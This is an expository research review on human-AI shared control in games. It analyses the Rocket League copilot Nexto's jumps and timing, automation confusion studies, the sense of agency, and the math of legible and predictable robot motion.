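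A few frames are not enough to confirm this. The opponent's position may also have mattered, and Nexto does not explain its choices. But the episode shows that a copilot can react promptly to everything its partner does to the car and still work against the partner's goal.

P12 needed to know where the car was going, and a marker on the charging pad might have been enough. But P10 lacked the skill to turn in the air, so a message announcing the turn would have been little help. A better remedy for P10 would be a copilot that doesn't start maneuvers its partner has to finish.

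### Seventy-two jumps

Nexto, the software copilot, may have confused people because it jumped so much. In P1's matches, it jumped 72 times, or about once every 4 seconds, while the human copilot jumped 13 times, or about once every 23 seconds. Since a flip takes two presses, Nexto's 72 jumps may represent as few as 36 separate maneuvers, but that would still be about one every 8 seconds.

P1 had never played Rocket League and so had not learned to expect these jumps, yet he preferred the software and found it more predictable. The number of jumps alone therefore cannot explain the confusion.

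Frequent jumps may be easier to get used to. When a car jumps every few seconds, the driver soon comes to expect it, whereas an occasional jump seems to need an explanation. P1 also jumped far less himself when he played with the software, so his presses would have had fewer chances to clash with the software's. He kept control of the steering, accelerator and boost, which may have helped him adjust his driving to the jumps.

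The timing of jumps probably matters more than their number. A hop on a straight run towards the ball barely disrupts the pilot, because the car lands pointing much the same way. P10's jump came in the middle of a reverse, when the pilot was relying on the wheels to keep the car lined up with the ball. One jump like that can cause more trouble than a dozen on a straight run. A simple count, even one as lopsided as 72 to 13, doesn't distinguish between them, so checking this would mean using the button logs to compare what pilots were doing during the jumps that confused them and during those that passed without comment.

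## How do differences in timing break coordination?

The human copilot's jump for P3 was the right move, but it came a fraction of a second too late to help. A software copilot can also act too early, before the pilot has had time to see a reason for the action. How serious either error is depends on how long each partner takes to respond to something on the screen by pressing a button.

### From seeing to pressing

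To respond to an event, a person has to notice it, decide what to do and move a finger. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) builds simulated players with human limits. It takes realistic durations for these steps from research on human perception and movement.

| Step | Typical duration in the simulation |
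|---|---|
| Perceiving and deciding | 80–110 milliseconds (ms) |
| Moving the finger | 60–80 ms |
| Recovering before the next action | 120–150 ms |
| Shortest possible press | 80 ms |

The first two steps together take 140 to 190 ms. These are simulation settings, not measurements of people playing. People occasionally react more slowly when their attention slips, so Simmons and colleagues drew each delay from a distribution with a long tail. On the usual reading of their settings, the tail adds about 40 ms, which brings the average to between 180 and 230 ms.

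The recovery step reflects what psychologists call the psychological refractory period. Ruiz Fernández, Leonhard and colleagues (2013) describe the typical finding that when two signals each require their own response, the second response gets slower as the signals get closer together in time. This is a problem for two people, or a person and a bot, sharing one car. Both partners respond to the same ball, so a bounce that makes the pilot start a turn may also make the copilot boost, just when the pilot is slowest to respond to the boost.

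The players in the Rocket League study may have needed more time than these figures, since muscle weakness can slow the movement itself. P7 had trouble pressing the brake button, and P9, who steered with two large buttons, sometimes hit both by mistake. The sessions did not include a reaction-time test, so nobody knows how much these difficulties slowed the players.

### How quickly the bot decides

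Mascetti and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how often Nexto can react. In their results, they report that the bot can react 15 times a second (every 66.7 ms), which they note is faster than human players. In their description of the software, however, the bot receives the state of the match every 15 frames, and the game runs at 120 frames a second, so the bot can make only 8 decisions a second (one every 125 ms). The software repeats the last action between decisions.

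Rolv-Arild's project page includes an instruction to run the game at 120 frames a second but does not give the decision interval. According to the page, the bot learned to play through RLGym, a toolkit for training Rocket League bots. In the setup described in RLGym's *Training an Agent*, each action lasts for 8 physics steps, and the physics runs at 120 steps a second, according to RLGym's *Game Values*. Eight steps therefore last 66.7 ms, which matches the first figure exactly.

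Nexto's developers could have changed that setting, but the bot probably trained at 15 decisions a second. The other figure, "every 15 frames", may be a slip for "15 times a second". If it is correct, the copilot held each action almost twice as long as it had in training, which would have made its play cruder and perhaps its jumps odder. The button logs should show which figure is right.

The bot's reaction time is, on average, half the interval between decisions plus a little time for computing, because an event can fall anywhere in that interval. The wait alone averages about 33 ms at the faster rate and 63 ms at the slower one. At either rate, the bot reacts much faster than any person.

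The choice between the two rates matters more for double jumps. To jump twice, the bot has to press, release and press again, so the two presses are at least two decisions apart, which is 133 ms at the faster rate and 250 ms at the slower one. If the pilot's stick sets the direction of the flip, a pilot who wants to center the stick when the car leaves the ground has only that long to do it. At the faster rate, the second press can come before even a quick pilot could respond to the first, while at the slower rate an alert pilot might just manage. Once the flip begins, the game keeps applying its turning force for up to 0.65 seconds, according to RLGym. That is long enough for the pilot to notice the mistake, but the pilot has little chance to undo it.

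### How far the car goes before the pilot responds

Suppose the copilot boosts without warning and the pilot takes 250 ms to respond. This round figure is a little above the simulated averages because the pilot was not expecting the boost. RLGym measures distance in one-centimeter units and caps a car's speed at 2,300 units, or 23 meters, per second. At top speed, the car travels 5.75 meters before the pilot responds, a little over three times the ball's width of 1.83 meters.

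But the boost isn't to blame for that distance. A car already at the cap gains no speed from boosting, so it would have gone just as far without it. To see what a boost changes, start the car at 14 meters a second. Boosting adds about 9.9 meters a second to its speed every second. Until the car reaches the cap, the extra distance is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time:

| Time since the boost began | Car's speed | Extra distance | In ball widths |
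|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 16.5 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.2 |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.0 m/s | 1.24 m | 0.7 |
| 1 second | 23.0 m/s (the cap) | 4.92 m | 2.7 |

A pilot who responds within 250 ms is about 30 centimeters from where they expected to be. That could spoil a precise shot at a ball crossing the car's path, but the car would probably still hit the ball. A pilot who spends a second working out what happened is almost five meters off. At least on a straight run, human reflexes are therefore a fairly small part of the problem, and confusion is a much bigger one. P3, who sometimes stopped playing when the software confused her, lost far more than a quarter of a second.

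The pilot may take a moment even to notice the boost. People detect a change in speed only when it is large enough relative to their starting speed, and Simmons and colleagues use a threshold of 7 to 11%, based on earlier experiments. At 14 meters a second, the car would have to boost for roughly 100 to 155 ms to reach that threshold. The pilot would usually notice the boost's flames and noise sooner, but might miss the flames while watching the ball.

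A jump is harder to correct than a boost, because braking can offset a boost but not a jump. Knowing that a jump is coming helps much more than responding quickly afterward.

### How people make their timing easier to anticipate

People face the same problem whenever they have to act together at a precise moment. *Making oneself predictable* (2011), by Cordula Vesper and colleagues, reports three experiments in which pairs had to coordinate key presses. Each person saw a signal and chose between two keys. In the first two experiments the partners tried to press at the same time, and in the third they tried to press in immediate succession.

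In all three, people's timing varied less from trial to trial than when they did the task alone. The less it varied, the better they coordinated. This relationship disappeared when two people did separate tasks side by side without intending to coordinate. This suggests that people steady their timing to help a partner, not merely because someone else is present.

In *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability*, Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues (2013) then tested a longer movement. Twenty-four students worked in pairs, each moving a cursor from a spaceship to a planet while avoiding an asteroid belt. The partners had to arrive together and were not allowed to talk, but a tone sounded whenever either of them arrived. In one condition, a board hid each partner and their screen from the other. In the second, the partners could see each other and both screens. Each condition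 had 96 trials.

When the partners couldn't see each other, they moved faster and their arrival times varied less. They arrived about as close together as when they could see each other. Pairs with less variable timing coordinated better even after the researchers controlled for speed, but speed made no difference once they controlled for variability. People seem to have sped up because faster movements are more regular, which helped them coordinate.

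The researchers also shuffled the trials, matching one partner's arrival with the other's from a different trial. This made the timing look worse in both conditions, but more so when the partners could see each other, because they had been adjusting to what their partner did on each attempt. They relied more on being consistent when their view was blocked.

These results rest partly on correlations, and the 2013 experiment had only 12 pairs. Its analysis also treated the 24 students as separate cases, although partners influence each other, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence. The task had one shared moment per trial, whereas drivers have to coordinate continuously. But the basic idea is convincing, and it fits the joint grasping experiments cited in *How does a partner's motor variability affect joint action?*, in which the leader moved more regularly so that the follower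 could predict the movement.

A copilot that controls the jump button leads during the jump, regardless of the partners' titles. The pilot can see the car but not what the copilot will do next, so the pilot is in much the same position as the students behind the board.

In the Rocket League study, the human pairs also found a way to avoid reacting to each other. P5 told the copilot to boost as soon as play started, and the copilot suggested the same tactic to P4. Kick-off gave both partners the same signal, so neither had to wait for the other to move. P7 shouted for a jump, which works less well under pressure because the copilot needs time to hear the word and press the button.

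Nexto's timing can seem irregular to the pilot, even though it makes decisions at regular intervals. It responds to details the pilot can't see, so it can jump at different moments in two situations that look the same to the pilot. P1 and P2, who found the software more predictable than the human, may have noticed a pattern in its timing, but the study did not test this. Someone could check this by choosing a visible event, such as the ball coming within a car's length, and measuring how much the delay before a jump varied with each copilot.

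### When a machine moves first

A machine can act before a person would and still leave them feeling in control. Cimolino and Graham describe a device that helps a person catch a falling ruler. A strap on the forearm electrically stimulates the muscles so that the hand closes faster than the person could close it alone. If the device fires before the person has noticed the ruler falling, they may not feel that they made the catch. Kasahara and colleagues therefore modified the device to fire later. The person still catches the ruler sooner than they would alone, and still feels in control.

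Simmons and colleagues' settings allow a rough estimate of how much speed the device loses by waiting. If it waits until the person has noticed the ruler and decided to grab it, it loses 80 to 110 ms but can still save most of the 60 to 80 ms that the movement would take. This is only arithmetic on their simulation, and the point at which people stop feeling responsible for a catch may well come earlier or later, and probably varies from person to person.

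The ruler task is a favorable case because the person already wants to do what the machine does. A copilot that jumps for a visible ball just after the pilot has thought of jumping might feel similar. But if the pilot wants to keep reversing, as P10 did, no delay will make the jump feel like the pilot's own.

Lane-keeping assistants, which steer a drifting car back towards the middle of its lane, offer a closer parallel to shared steering. Cimolino and Graham note that the driver and the motor may be turning the same wheel at once. If the motor starts turning before the driver wants to, the driver feels the pull immediately and can give in or hold the wheel still. In four of the five lane-keeping systems they classify, the driver responds to what the assistant does. Their survey compares designs, so it does not measure how often drivers fight the motor or whether they steer worse when they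 do.

P3 had no such warning when she shared the steering. Her buttons and stick did not move when her partner steered, so she could only tell from the car's path. Averaging the inputs also weakens a turn when partners agree on it but start at different times. Suppose both want a full left turn lasting 250 ms, and the copilot starts 250 ms before the pilot. The two inputs never overlap, so the car makes two half-strength turns in a row instead of the one sharp turn either partner would have made alone. It turns about as far but takes twice as long, and the ball may be gone by then.

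### Would slowing the copilot help?

One way to slow a bot is to let it decide less often, which may reduce its skill surprisingly little. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (2026) describes agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II that learned how long to wait between decisions. They usually chose fairly long gaps, with little regard for what was happening in the fight, and fixed gaps of similar length also worked well. Long gaps may work less well in Rocket League, because a car in the air needs frequent small corrections and a copilot has to work with a partner, which the fighting agents did not.

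But deciding less often would also make the copilot's timing less regular. With one decision every 250 ms, the bot might respond to a bounce almost at once or a quarter of a second later, depending on when in the cycle the bounce happened. If Vesper and colleagues are right that partners need regular timing, this would make coordination harder.

A fixed delay would avoid that problem. The bot would always see everything, say, 200 ms late. But a ball moving at 20 meters a second travels four meters in that time, more than twice its own width, so Nexto would aim at a place the ball had already left. People compensate for their own delays by predicting where things will be. Nexto trained without a delay, so the developers would probably have to retrain it, as Simmons and colleagues did with their simulated players.

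Delaying both partners' inputs by the same amount to keep them in step would be a mistake. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* cites research showing that people feel less in control when the result of their own action comes late. Pilots who already struggle to tell what they are doing would find it even harder with the delay.

Slowing the copilot would mostly help when the pilot needs only another moment to see why an action makes sense. It wouldn't help the pilot understand a flip for speed or a jump at a ball off the screen, and P10's jump would have been just as baffling slightly later. A slower copilot would also miss some of the saves that the software made with P2, P4, P6 and P12.

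It would be better to slow only the actions that can wait. A flip that gets the car somewhere slightly sooner can usually wait until the pilot has finished a turn, but a jump to stop a goal can't. The copilot would need to know what the pilot is pressing, which GamePals can already pass on, and to tell urgent jumps from optional ones. Mascetti and colleagues ran their bot at a single speed, so their study did not test whether pilots would notice the difference. A first test could have the same pilots play with the same bot, with and without a short delay on its optional jumps, and count how often each version interrupts a turn.

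## Do players know which actions are the AI's?

A copilot can jump at the right moment and still mislead a pilot who thinks they made the jump. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how players come to hold mistaken beliefs about what they control and what the program controls. They call these beliefs automation confusion.

### Two games with one button

The researchers recruited ten adults who had played less than 100 hours of video games in their lives. Eight were women, and the average age was 38.8. Six were parents who wanted to play with their children, and the other four felt left out when friends or siblings played. All ten played two games for about 15 minutes each, using only the spacebar.

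Ninja Showdown is a fighting game based on rock, paper, scissors. Swords beat bombs, bombs beat darts, and darts beat swords. Pressing the spacebar makes the player's ninja, Emi, use her sword. If the player doesn't press it, the program picks the bomb or the dart. The opponent shows his weapon before the countdown ends, so the player has a moment to decide whether to press the spacebar.

The other game was a remake of Spelunky, in which an explorer runs through caves full of snakes and bats. The program does all the running, jumping and climbing. When the player presses the spacebar, the program chooses whether the explorer uses a whip, a rope, a bomb or nothing.

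The researchers tried hard to prevent confusion. They read out an explanation of what the spacebar did, began each game with a tutorial, and included cues in both games. In Ninja Showdown, a thought bubble beside Emi showed the weapon she would use if the player did nothing, and a speech bubble showed the program's final choice. In Spelunky, a thought bubble showed which item the spacebar would trigger, and a recorded voice said "Nah" or "Huh" when a press had no effect.

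Players thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded where they looked and the games logged every key they pressed. In interviews of about half an hour, the researchers asked players which actions they had believed they could control. They analyzed the data using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from the data and revise them as each new session comes in.

All ten managed to play both games, but nine became confused about the controls at least once. The exception was a 53-year-old man who had played a few puzzle and sports games.

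### Wrong beliefs about the controls

Cimolino and colleagues sorted the players' mistakes into five kinds. The first two concern who caused an action, and the other three concern the rules players used to explain what they saw.

| Error | The player's belief | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-attribution | "I control this," when the program does | Five players thought at some point that they could make the explorer jump |
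| Under-attribution | "I don't control this," when they do | A woman expected a bomb, got the sword, and decided she controlled neither ninja |
| No rule | No explanation for something that happens | A woman who knew only about the whip was alarmed when the spacebar threw a bomb |
| Overly simple rule | A rule that leaves out some of the outcomes | A man knew that the spacebar made the explorer act, but not which action to expect |
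| Extra rule | A rule that matches nothing in the game | A woman pressed the left or right end of the spacebar to steer the explorer |

Some of these beliefs came from habit. Two players who had played similar games as children began tapping along with the explorer's jumps at once. Others guessed from names, like the woman who tried "j" for jump. The researchers suspect the biggest cause was wanting more control. One player had seen Emi choose losing weapons. She reasoned that somebody had to be able to choose the right one, and that she herself was the only other person there.

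### How testing a button can confirm a mistake

Confused players often tried to work out the controls by pressing things. One woman suspected that the "b" key made Emi use the bomb. She pressed it, Emi happened to use the bomb, and she took this as proof.

Such coincidences are common when a program is acting at the same time. Suppose the program picks the bomb and the dart equally often. The "b" key will then seem to work in half of all tests, and twice in a row in a quarter of them. What the player needs to know is how much difference the key makes:

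effect of the key = P(bomb if pressed) − P(bomb if not pressed) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

A player who presses the key learns only about the first probability. To learn about the second, they have to leave the key alone and watch, which Cimolino and colleagues call contemplation. The researchers found that pressing buttons to explore or confirm led some players to form superstitions, while watching helped to dispel them. The players who formed the most accurate beliefs both pressed buttons and watched.

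Two other habits made it especially hard for players to learn which actions were the program's. In *shadowing*, players pressed the button along with something the program was already doing, so nearly every press coincided with the action. A woman who shadowed the explorer's jumps felt that she was causing some of them but noticed, more usefully, that he also jumped when she hadn't pressed anything. In *mashing*, players pressed the button over and over with no particular aim, so they couldn't compare what happened when they pressed it with what happened when they didn't. One woman mashed the spacebar, believing it would always win, and often failed to notice when she lost.

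Players reacted to frustration in different ways. One woman who wanted to rescue Emi from a bad choice eventually stopped looking for other keys, studied the game, and realized that she could override the choice with the sword. Three others became so frustrated that they gave up trying to understand what was happening.

### Five players misread the same cue

Five of the ten players thought the bubble beside Emi predicted the *opponent's* weapon. They relied on the bubble and didn't look at the opponent, who was already holding his weapon.

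One of them chose the sword because she expected a bomb. The opponent was holding a dart, so she lost, laughed, and said she didn't think she understood the rules. If the bubble showed a bomb, as her choice suggests, she would have won by doing nothing. The rules of the game give these results whenever the bubble shows a bomb:

| Opponent's weapon | Player presses (sword) | Player does nothing (bomb) | Better choice |
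|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Tie | Loss | Press |
| Bomb | Win | Tie | Press |
| Dart | Loss | Win | Do nothing |

A player who misreads the bubble will press in all three cases. Pressing is the better choice in two of them, so the player loses points only when the opponent has a dart. This may partly explain why players didn't notice the mistake sooner. Another of the five noticed that the opponent had a sword when she had expected a bomb, although pressing had saved her from losing the round. Over the next several rounds, she compared the bubble with what each ninja did and worked out that it showed Emi's own plans.

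The misreading shows that players may not know whose action a cue refers to, even when the cue is accurate and a tutorial explains it. Research on software for group work separates cues about *what* someone is doing from cues about *who* is doing it. Emi's bubble named the weapon, but players had to infer the owner from where the bubble appeared. In a fight, people mostly want to know what the opponent will do next, so they may have assumed the bubble showed that.

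Everyone in the study had cues, so we can't tell how confused players would have been without them, or whether the cues did more harm than good. The mistake also depended on the opponent using the same weapons as Emi. A Rocket League pilot is less likely to mistake a marker on their own car for the opponent's plan, but could misread it in some other way. For example, P8 suggested arrows to show when the copilot was about to intervene, but a pilot might take an arrow as an instruction to steer.

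Other cues failed for simpler reasons. One player could not understand the item bubble in Spelunky, and another pressed the spacebar so often that he rarely had time to see it. Cimolino and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having Emi say her choice aloud and having games train players beforehand and quiz them on what is happening.

Their study also can't fully separate confusion about the automation from confusion about the games, because participants did not play manual versions for comparison. Nine of the ten said they would have preferred to play without automation. The researchers let one of them try Spelunky with full controls, and she couldn't get across the first platforms. The study left out experienced players, so it can't show whether familiarity with games would have prevented the mistakes.

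### The same mistakes in Rocket League

The Rocket League players had a better chance of keeping track, since they played games regularly and had chosen the division of controls themselves. Still, Mascetti and colleagues found that P2, P4, P6 and P9 sometimes forgot which actions were theirs. P9 couldn't understand why the car kept jumping, even though he had kept only the steering and given the jump to the copilot.

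P5 and P12 made a different kind of mistake, about who had caused a particular event. P5 took credit for a jump the software had made. He shared the jump button with the software, so knowing who controlled which button wasn't enough to tell whose jump it was. He would have had to remember whether he had just pressed the button. Players with partitioned control can work out who acted if they remember who has which button.

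P12 boosted at the right time to reach the ball, but the software failed to hit it, and she thought the miss was her fault. When someone told her she was winning, she gave all the credit to the copilot, whether it was the human or the software. She was unhappy with her own skill, which may explain both reactions.

Mascetti and colleagues saw confusion with both the human and software copilots, so they extended the idea to human partners and renamed it collaboration confusion. This makes sense because the screen shows one car no matter who is pressing the buttons. But P5's and P12's mistakes happened with the software, and the study doesn't compare how often players misjudged the cause with each copilot. A human can also clear up a misunderstanding by talking, as the copilot did when he explained the handbrake. Human copilots may therefore cause the same confusion, but for less time.

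Researchers could easily measure these mistakes by pausing a replay after a jump, asking the pilot whether they or the AI made it, and checking the answer against the button log.

### How a wrong attribution spoils the next attempt

Partners get better at coordinating by learning from what just happened. If P12 concluded from the miss that she shouldn't have boosted, she would hold back next time, and the car might reach the ball too late. She would also learn nothing about how the copilot steered, even though it was steering when the car missed.

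P5's mistake could cause trouble even though the jump went well. If he believed his own timing had produced the jump, he might press the button at the same point in the next attack. The software might jump there too, and two presses close together can flip the car. If he had known the software made the jump, he could have left the next one to it. The study did not trace what either player did next, so whether this happened is unknown.

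Wrong attributions also distort a pilot's view of the copilot. If a pilot takes credit for the copilot's successful jumps and blames it for the failed ones, even a perfectly consistent copilot will look clumsy. The pilot will also have trouble predicting when it will jump, because they are not counting most of its successful jumps.

People can keep believing what they were first told about who controls a character, even after control changes. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 24 people interview a virtual human. The researchers told each participant at the start whether a person or a computer was controlling it. In two of the four conditions, they secretly switched the controller after the second of five questions. Participants' judgments stayed close to what they had first been told, with no evidence of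 a change after the switch.

The same experimenter recorded the computer's answers and played the human part live, so participants may have had few differences to notice. They were also judging someone they were talking to, whereas a pilot gets feedback from their own button presses. Still, the experiment suggests that a pilot who starts with the wrong idea may not correct it just by continuing to play.

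### Feeling in control and being right about it

Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects the *sense of agency*. One influential theory is that people predict the result of a movement, compare it with what happens, and feel that they caused it if the two match. People also infer from a good outcome that they were in control.

Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, tested these two influences against each other. Seventeen students used the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square. In half of the trials, once the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer secretly ignored commands that would have turned it away. The dot responded to the keys after 100, 400 or 700 ms. With the two longer delays, students felt *more* in control and finished faster when the computer ignored some of their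 commands. At 100 ms, the help made no significant difference to their speed or sense of control.

This could be why some pilots felt well supported by the software. A player who thinks the team is doing well may feel more in control, whoever is responsible for the success.

But help that improves results can also reduce the sense of agency. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm with a joystick while a program steered it straight towards an object. The system blended the two directions according to the formula

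output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

At α = 0 the user had full control, and at α = 1 the program chose the direction. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but people tended to feel less in control (the correlation between agency and path length was 0.52). Most people could not detect a change of 0.1 in α, but more than half could detect a change of 0.2.

Two differences between the experiments might explain their opposite results. Long delays in Wen and colleagues' task made it hard for students to match a key press with its effect, so they had more reason to judge by results. Their computer also only removed commands, whereas Collier and colleagues' program moved the arm in directions the user hadn't chosen. Most Rocket League pilots had something in between, because their own stick worked as usual but the car also made jumps they hadn't asked for. Collier and colleagues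 caution that their results may not apply to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

Whether help is correct also seems to affect people's sense of agency. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* compares its results with an earlier reaching task, in which correct help lowered the agency score by 0.08 and incorrect help by 0.2. In the walking study, the average score fell from 0.8 when the exoskeleton was inactive to 0.49 when it helped people walk, even though they had tuned the help themselves.

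An unyielding partner can take away nearly all sense of control. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), 46 students pressed virtual buttons with a cursor that they moved alone, with a computer or with another student. When they shared control, the cursor sat midway between the two partners' positions, and a motorized arm pulled each student's hand towards it. On a scale from −3 to +3, students rated their agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer.

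The average for human pairs combines students who felt in control with students who didn't. Those who did were usually the ones leading the movement. The computer always led. It picked a button at random and never switched, so the low score may reflect this inflexibility more than the fact that the partner was a computer. The students also knew whether their partner was a human or a computer, which could have affected their ratings.

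Indirect evidence about the sense of agency is mixed. Woolford and Suzuki also had students estimate the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to underestimate when they feel that they caused the effect. The estimates did not differ overall between working alone, with a computer and with a person. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) describes an earlier study by Obhi and Hall, who found an implicit sense of agency in human pairs but not in people working with a computer.

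Nexto did not yield to its partner either, but most pilots had sole control of the steering, so it couldn't steer them off course in the same way. P5 said that when things went well, "I felt part of the action because I was doing everything else."

Designers who aim only for a strong sense of agency may encourage false beliefs. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* recommends letting operators keep working the controls "even if this is not entirely reflected in the output", while automation improves their results. That may feel good, but presses that did nothing helped mislead the players of Ninja Showdown. Well-timed help carries a similar risk. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, note that people in earlier experiments, including the one with muscle stimulation, may have kept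 their sense of control because they mistook the machine's action for their own. P5 made the same mistake with the jump.

Davis and colleagues tested whether people would still feel in control when they could physically feel the machine at work. Twenty people without limb differences used a shoulder harness to close a simulated gripper on a slipping object. A robotic assistant also began to close it, 0 to 600 ms after the slip began. People felt more in control when the help came closer to their own reaction time, and they still stopped the object sooner than they could alone. This was true even though they knew about the help and noticed that it improved their performance. As with the falling ruler, the machine's actions always matched the person's goal. Even so, a pilot can evidently feel in control without mistaking the copilot's actions for their own.

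## How can legibility and predictability be measured and planned for?

A pilot may know that the copilot made a jump without knowing why it jumped or what will happen next. Designers need a way to score the copilot's possible actions so that it can pick one the pilot is likely to understand. Dragan and colleagues developed such scores for robot motion in 2013, and other researchers have since adapted the idea to step-by-step decisions and shared control.

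### The two scores

Both scores rest on the principle of rational action, an assumption from psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. A cost function, C, measures inefficiency. For a hand reaching across a table, it could be the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly used half the squared speed, added up over the movement, which favors smooth, direct motion.

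The less a path costs, the more an observer expects it:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here ξ (xi) is the path from start to goal, C[ξ] is its cost, and exp(−C[ξ]) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −C[ξ]. A path with zero cost scores 1, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

Legibility depends on what the observer believes along the way:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | ξ up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

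| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G\* | The goal the robot is really heading for |
| ξ up to t | The part of the path the observer has seen by time t |
| P(G\* \| ξ up to t) | The probability the observer gives to the true goal after seeing that part |
| f(t) | A weight that is larger early in the movement, such as T − t |
| T | The duration of the whole movement |

The score is therefore a weighted average, from 0 to 1, of the observer's belief in the true goal. With the weight T − t, belief a quarter of the way through counts three times as much as belief three quarters of the way through. Early clues count more because almost any path reveals its goal by the end.

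The observer's belief comes from asking how much of a detour the path so far would be for each goal. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, the probability of a goal G is approximately

P(G | path from S to Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

C[S→Q] is the cost so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting from the start to G. P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before anything moved. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

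### An example with a ball and a charging pad

Suppose a copilot is steering towards the ball, and a charging pad lies in nearly the same direction. The pilot thinks the two goals equally likely, and the cheapest path to either one costs 4. The copilot can drive straight at the ball or swing out first on the side away from the pad. Partway along, the costs stand as follows:

| | Direct path | Exaggerated path |
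|---|---|---|
| Cost already spent | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the ball | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Lowest remaining cost to the pad | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Total cost of reaching the ball | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Probability the pilot gives to the ball | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The cost already spent and the starting cost of 4 are the same for both goals, so they cancel out, leaving only the remaining costs:

direct: P(ball) = exp(−3.0) ÷ [exp(−3.0) + exp(−3.2)] = 0.55

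exaggerated: P(ball) = exp(−3.2) ÷ [exp(−3.2) + exp(−4.2)] = 0.73

On the direct path, the pilot can do little better than guess whether the target is the ball or the pad. The swing makes the ball nearly three times as likely as the pad, because a driver heading for the pad would be unlikely to go that way. The swing also adds 0.3 to the total cost of reaching the ball, which lowers the predictability score by about a quarter, from 0.018 to 0.014.

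These probabilities also depend on the scale of the costs. Doubling every cost in the table would raise the ball's probability on the exaggerated path from 0.73 to 0.88, even though the car would drive the same route. A designer would have to set the scale by comparing the formula's probabilities with real people's guesses.

How much the copilot should exaggerate its path depends on where the goals are. In Dragan and Srinivasa's calculations, the robot needs to exaggerate more when the goals are close together, and also when they are near the robot, because going to the wrong one would be only a small detour. But if the true goal lies between two others, such as a ball with a pad on each side, the direct path is the most legible, since leaning either way would suggest one of the neighbors.

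### Do the scores match what people see?

Dragan and Srinivasa describe an online experiment that tested both scores on 432 people. Its videos showed a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm moving towards one of two nearby objects. In each video, the dot, robot or arm either took the path with the higher predictability score or bent outward along a path with a higher legibility score.

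One study measured predictability by telling people the goal, asking them to imagine and draw the path they expected, and then having them rate how well a video of the motion matched it. To measure legibility, the study asked a separate group to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Correct answers earned more points the earlier they came, and wrong answers earned none.

The bent paths averaged 6.75 points for legibility, against 5.73 for the direct ones. Guessing at random moments would have scored about 2.5. The direct paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. So the bent paths were more legible and the direct ones more predictable, as the theory predicts, but both effects were small, with the type of path explaining only about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

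HERB was an exception, as people found its direct reach no more predictable than its bent one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object to avoid knocking it over. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. All of these expectations were rational, but they reflected different ideas of what would be efficient for an unfamiliar machine, so a single cost function couldn't describe them all.

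The result for the human arm is also less certain than it looks. The researchers count it as support for the theory, but the p-value they report for predictability is 0.28, which would not be significant. That number may be a misprint for 0.028.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had a computer start from the direct path and improve its legibility score step by step. They proved that with two goals and their usual cost function, the score can always be improved. Each step pushes the path further from the wrong goal, so the motion can become arbitrarily strange while its score keeps rising.

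Real observers don't behave this way, because they can conclude that the robot is broken or is doing something else entirely. The formula leaves out this possibility, since it divides all of the probability among the listed goals. The example shows how much this matters. Give "something else" a fixed weight of 0.05, compared with a weight of 1 for a goal that the path suits perfectly, and add a wild path that is 4 units costlier than necessary for the ball and 8 units costlier than necessary for the pad:

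| Path | P(ball) with two goals | P(ball) with "something else" added |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Exaggerated | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Wild | 0.98 | 0.27 |

The weight of 0.05 is invented, but any fixed weight eventually has the same effect. A mild swing still helps, but an extreme one mostly convinces the observer that neither goal is right.

Dragan and Srinivasa kept their formula but limited the path's cost. They call the set of paths below the limit a *trust region*, because it is where they trust the formula to describe real people. To find a good limit, they showed 297 people a dot following either the direct path or one of six increasingly exaggerated paths, whose cost limits doubled from 10 to 320. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then leveled off.

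The researchers had expected legibility to fall at the highest limits, but it didn't. However, with the most exaggerated path, people tended either to answer almost at once or to wait until the end, so the test provided little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people answered after seeing only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often correct with a limit of 40 than with the direct path or a limit of 320. At 320, they were also significantly more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

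The limit of 40 applies only to that experiment. A designer of a Rocket League copilot would need to find the equivalent limit for a car, and probably for each pilot, because people differ in how much odd behavior they tolerate before they stop looking for a reason for it.

### What legible motion did for a team

Working with a robot is much harder than watching a video of one. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of four colored cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the matching color. The person could start as soon as they worked out which cup the robot was reaching for.

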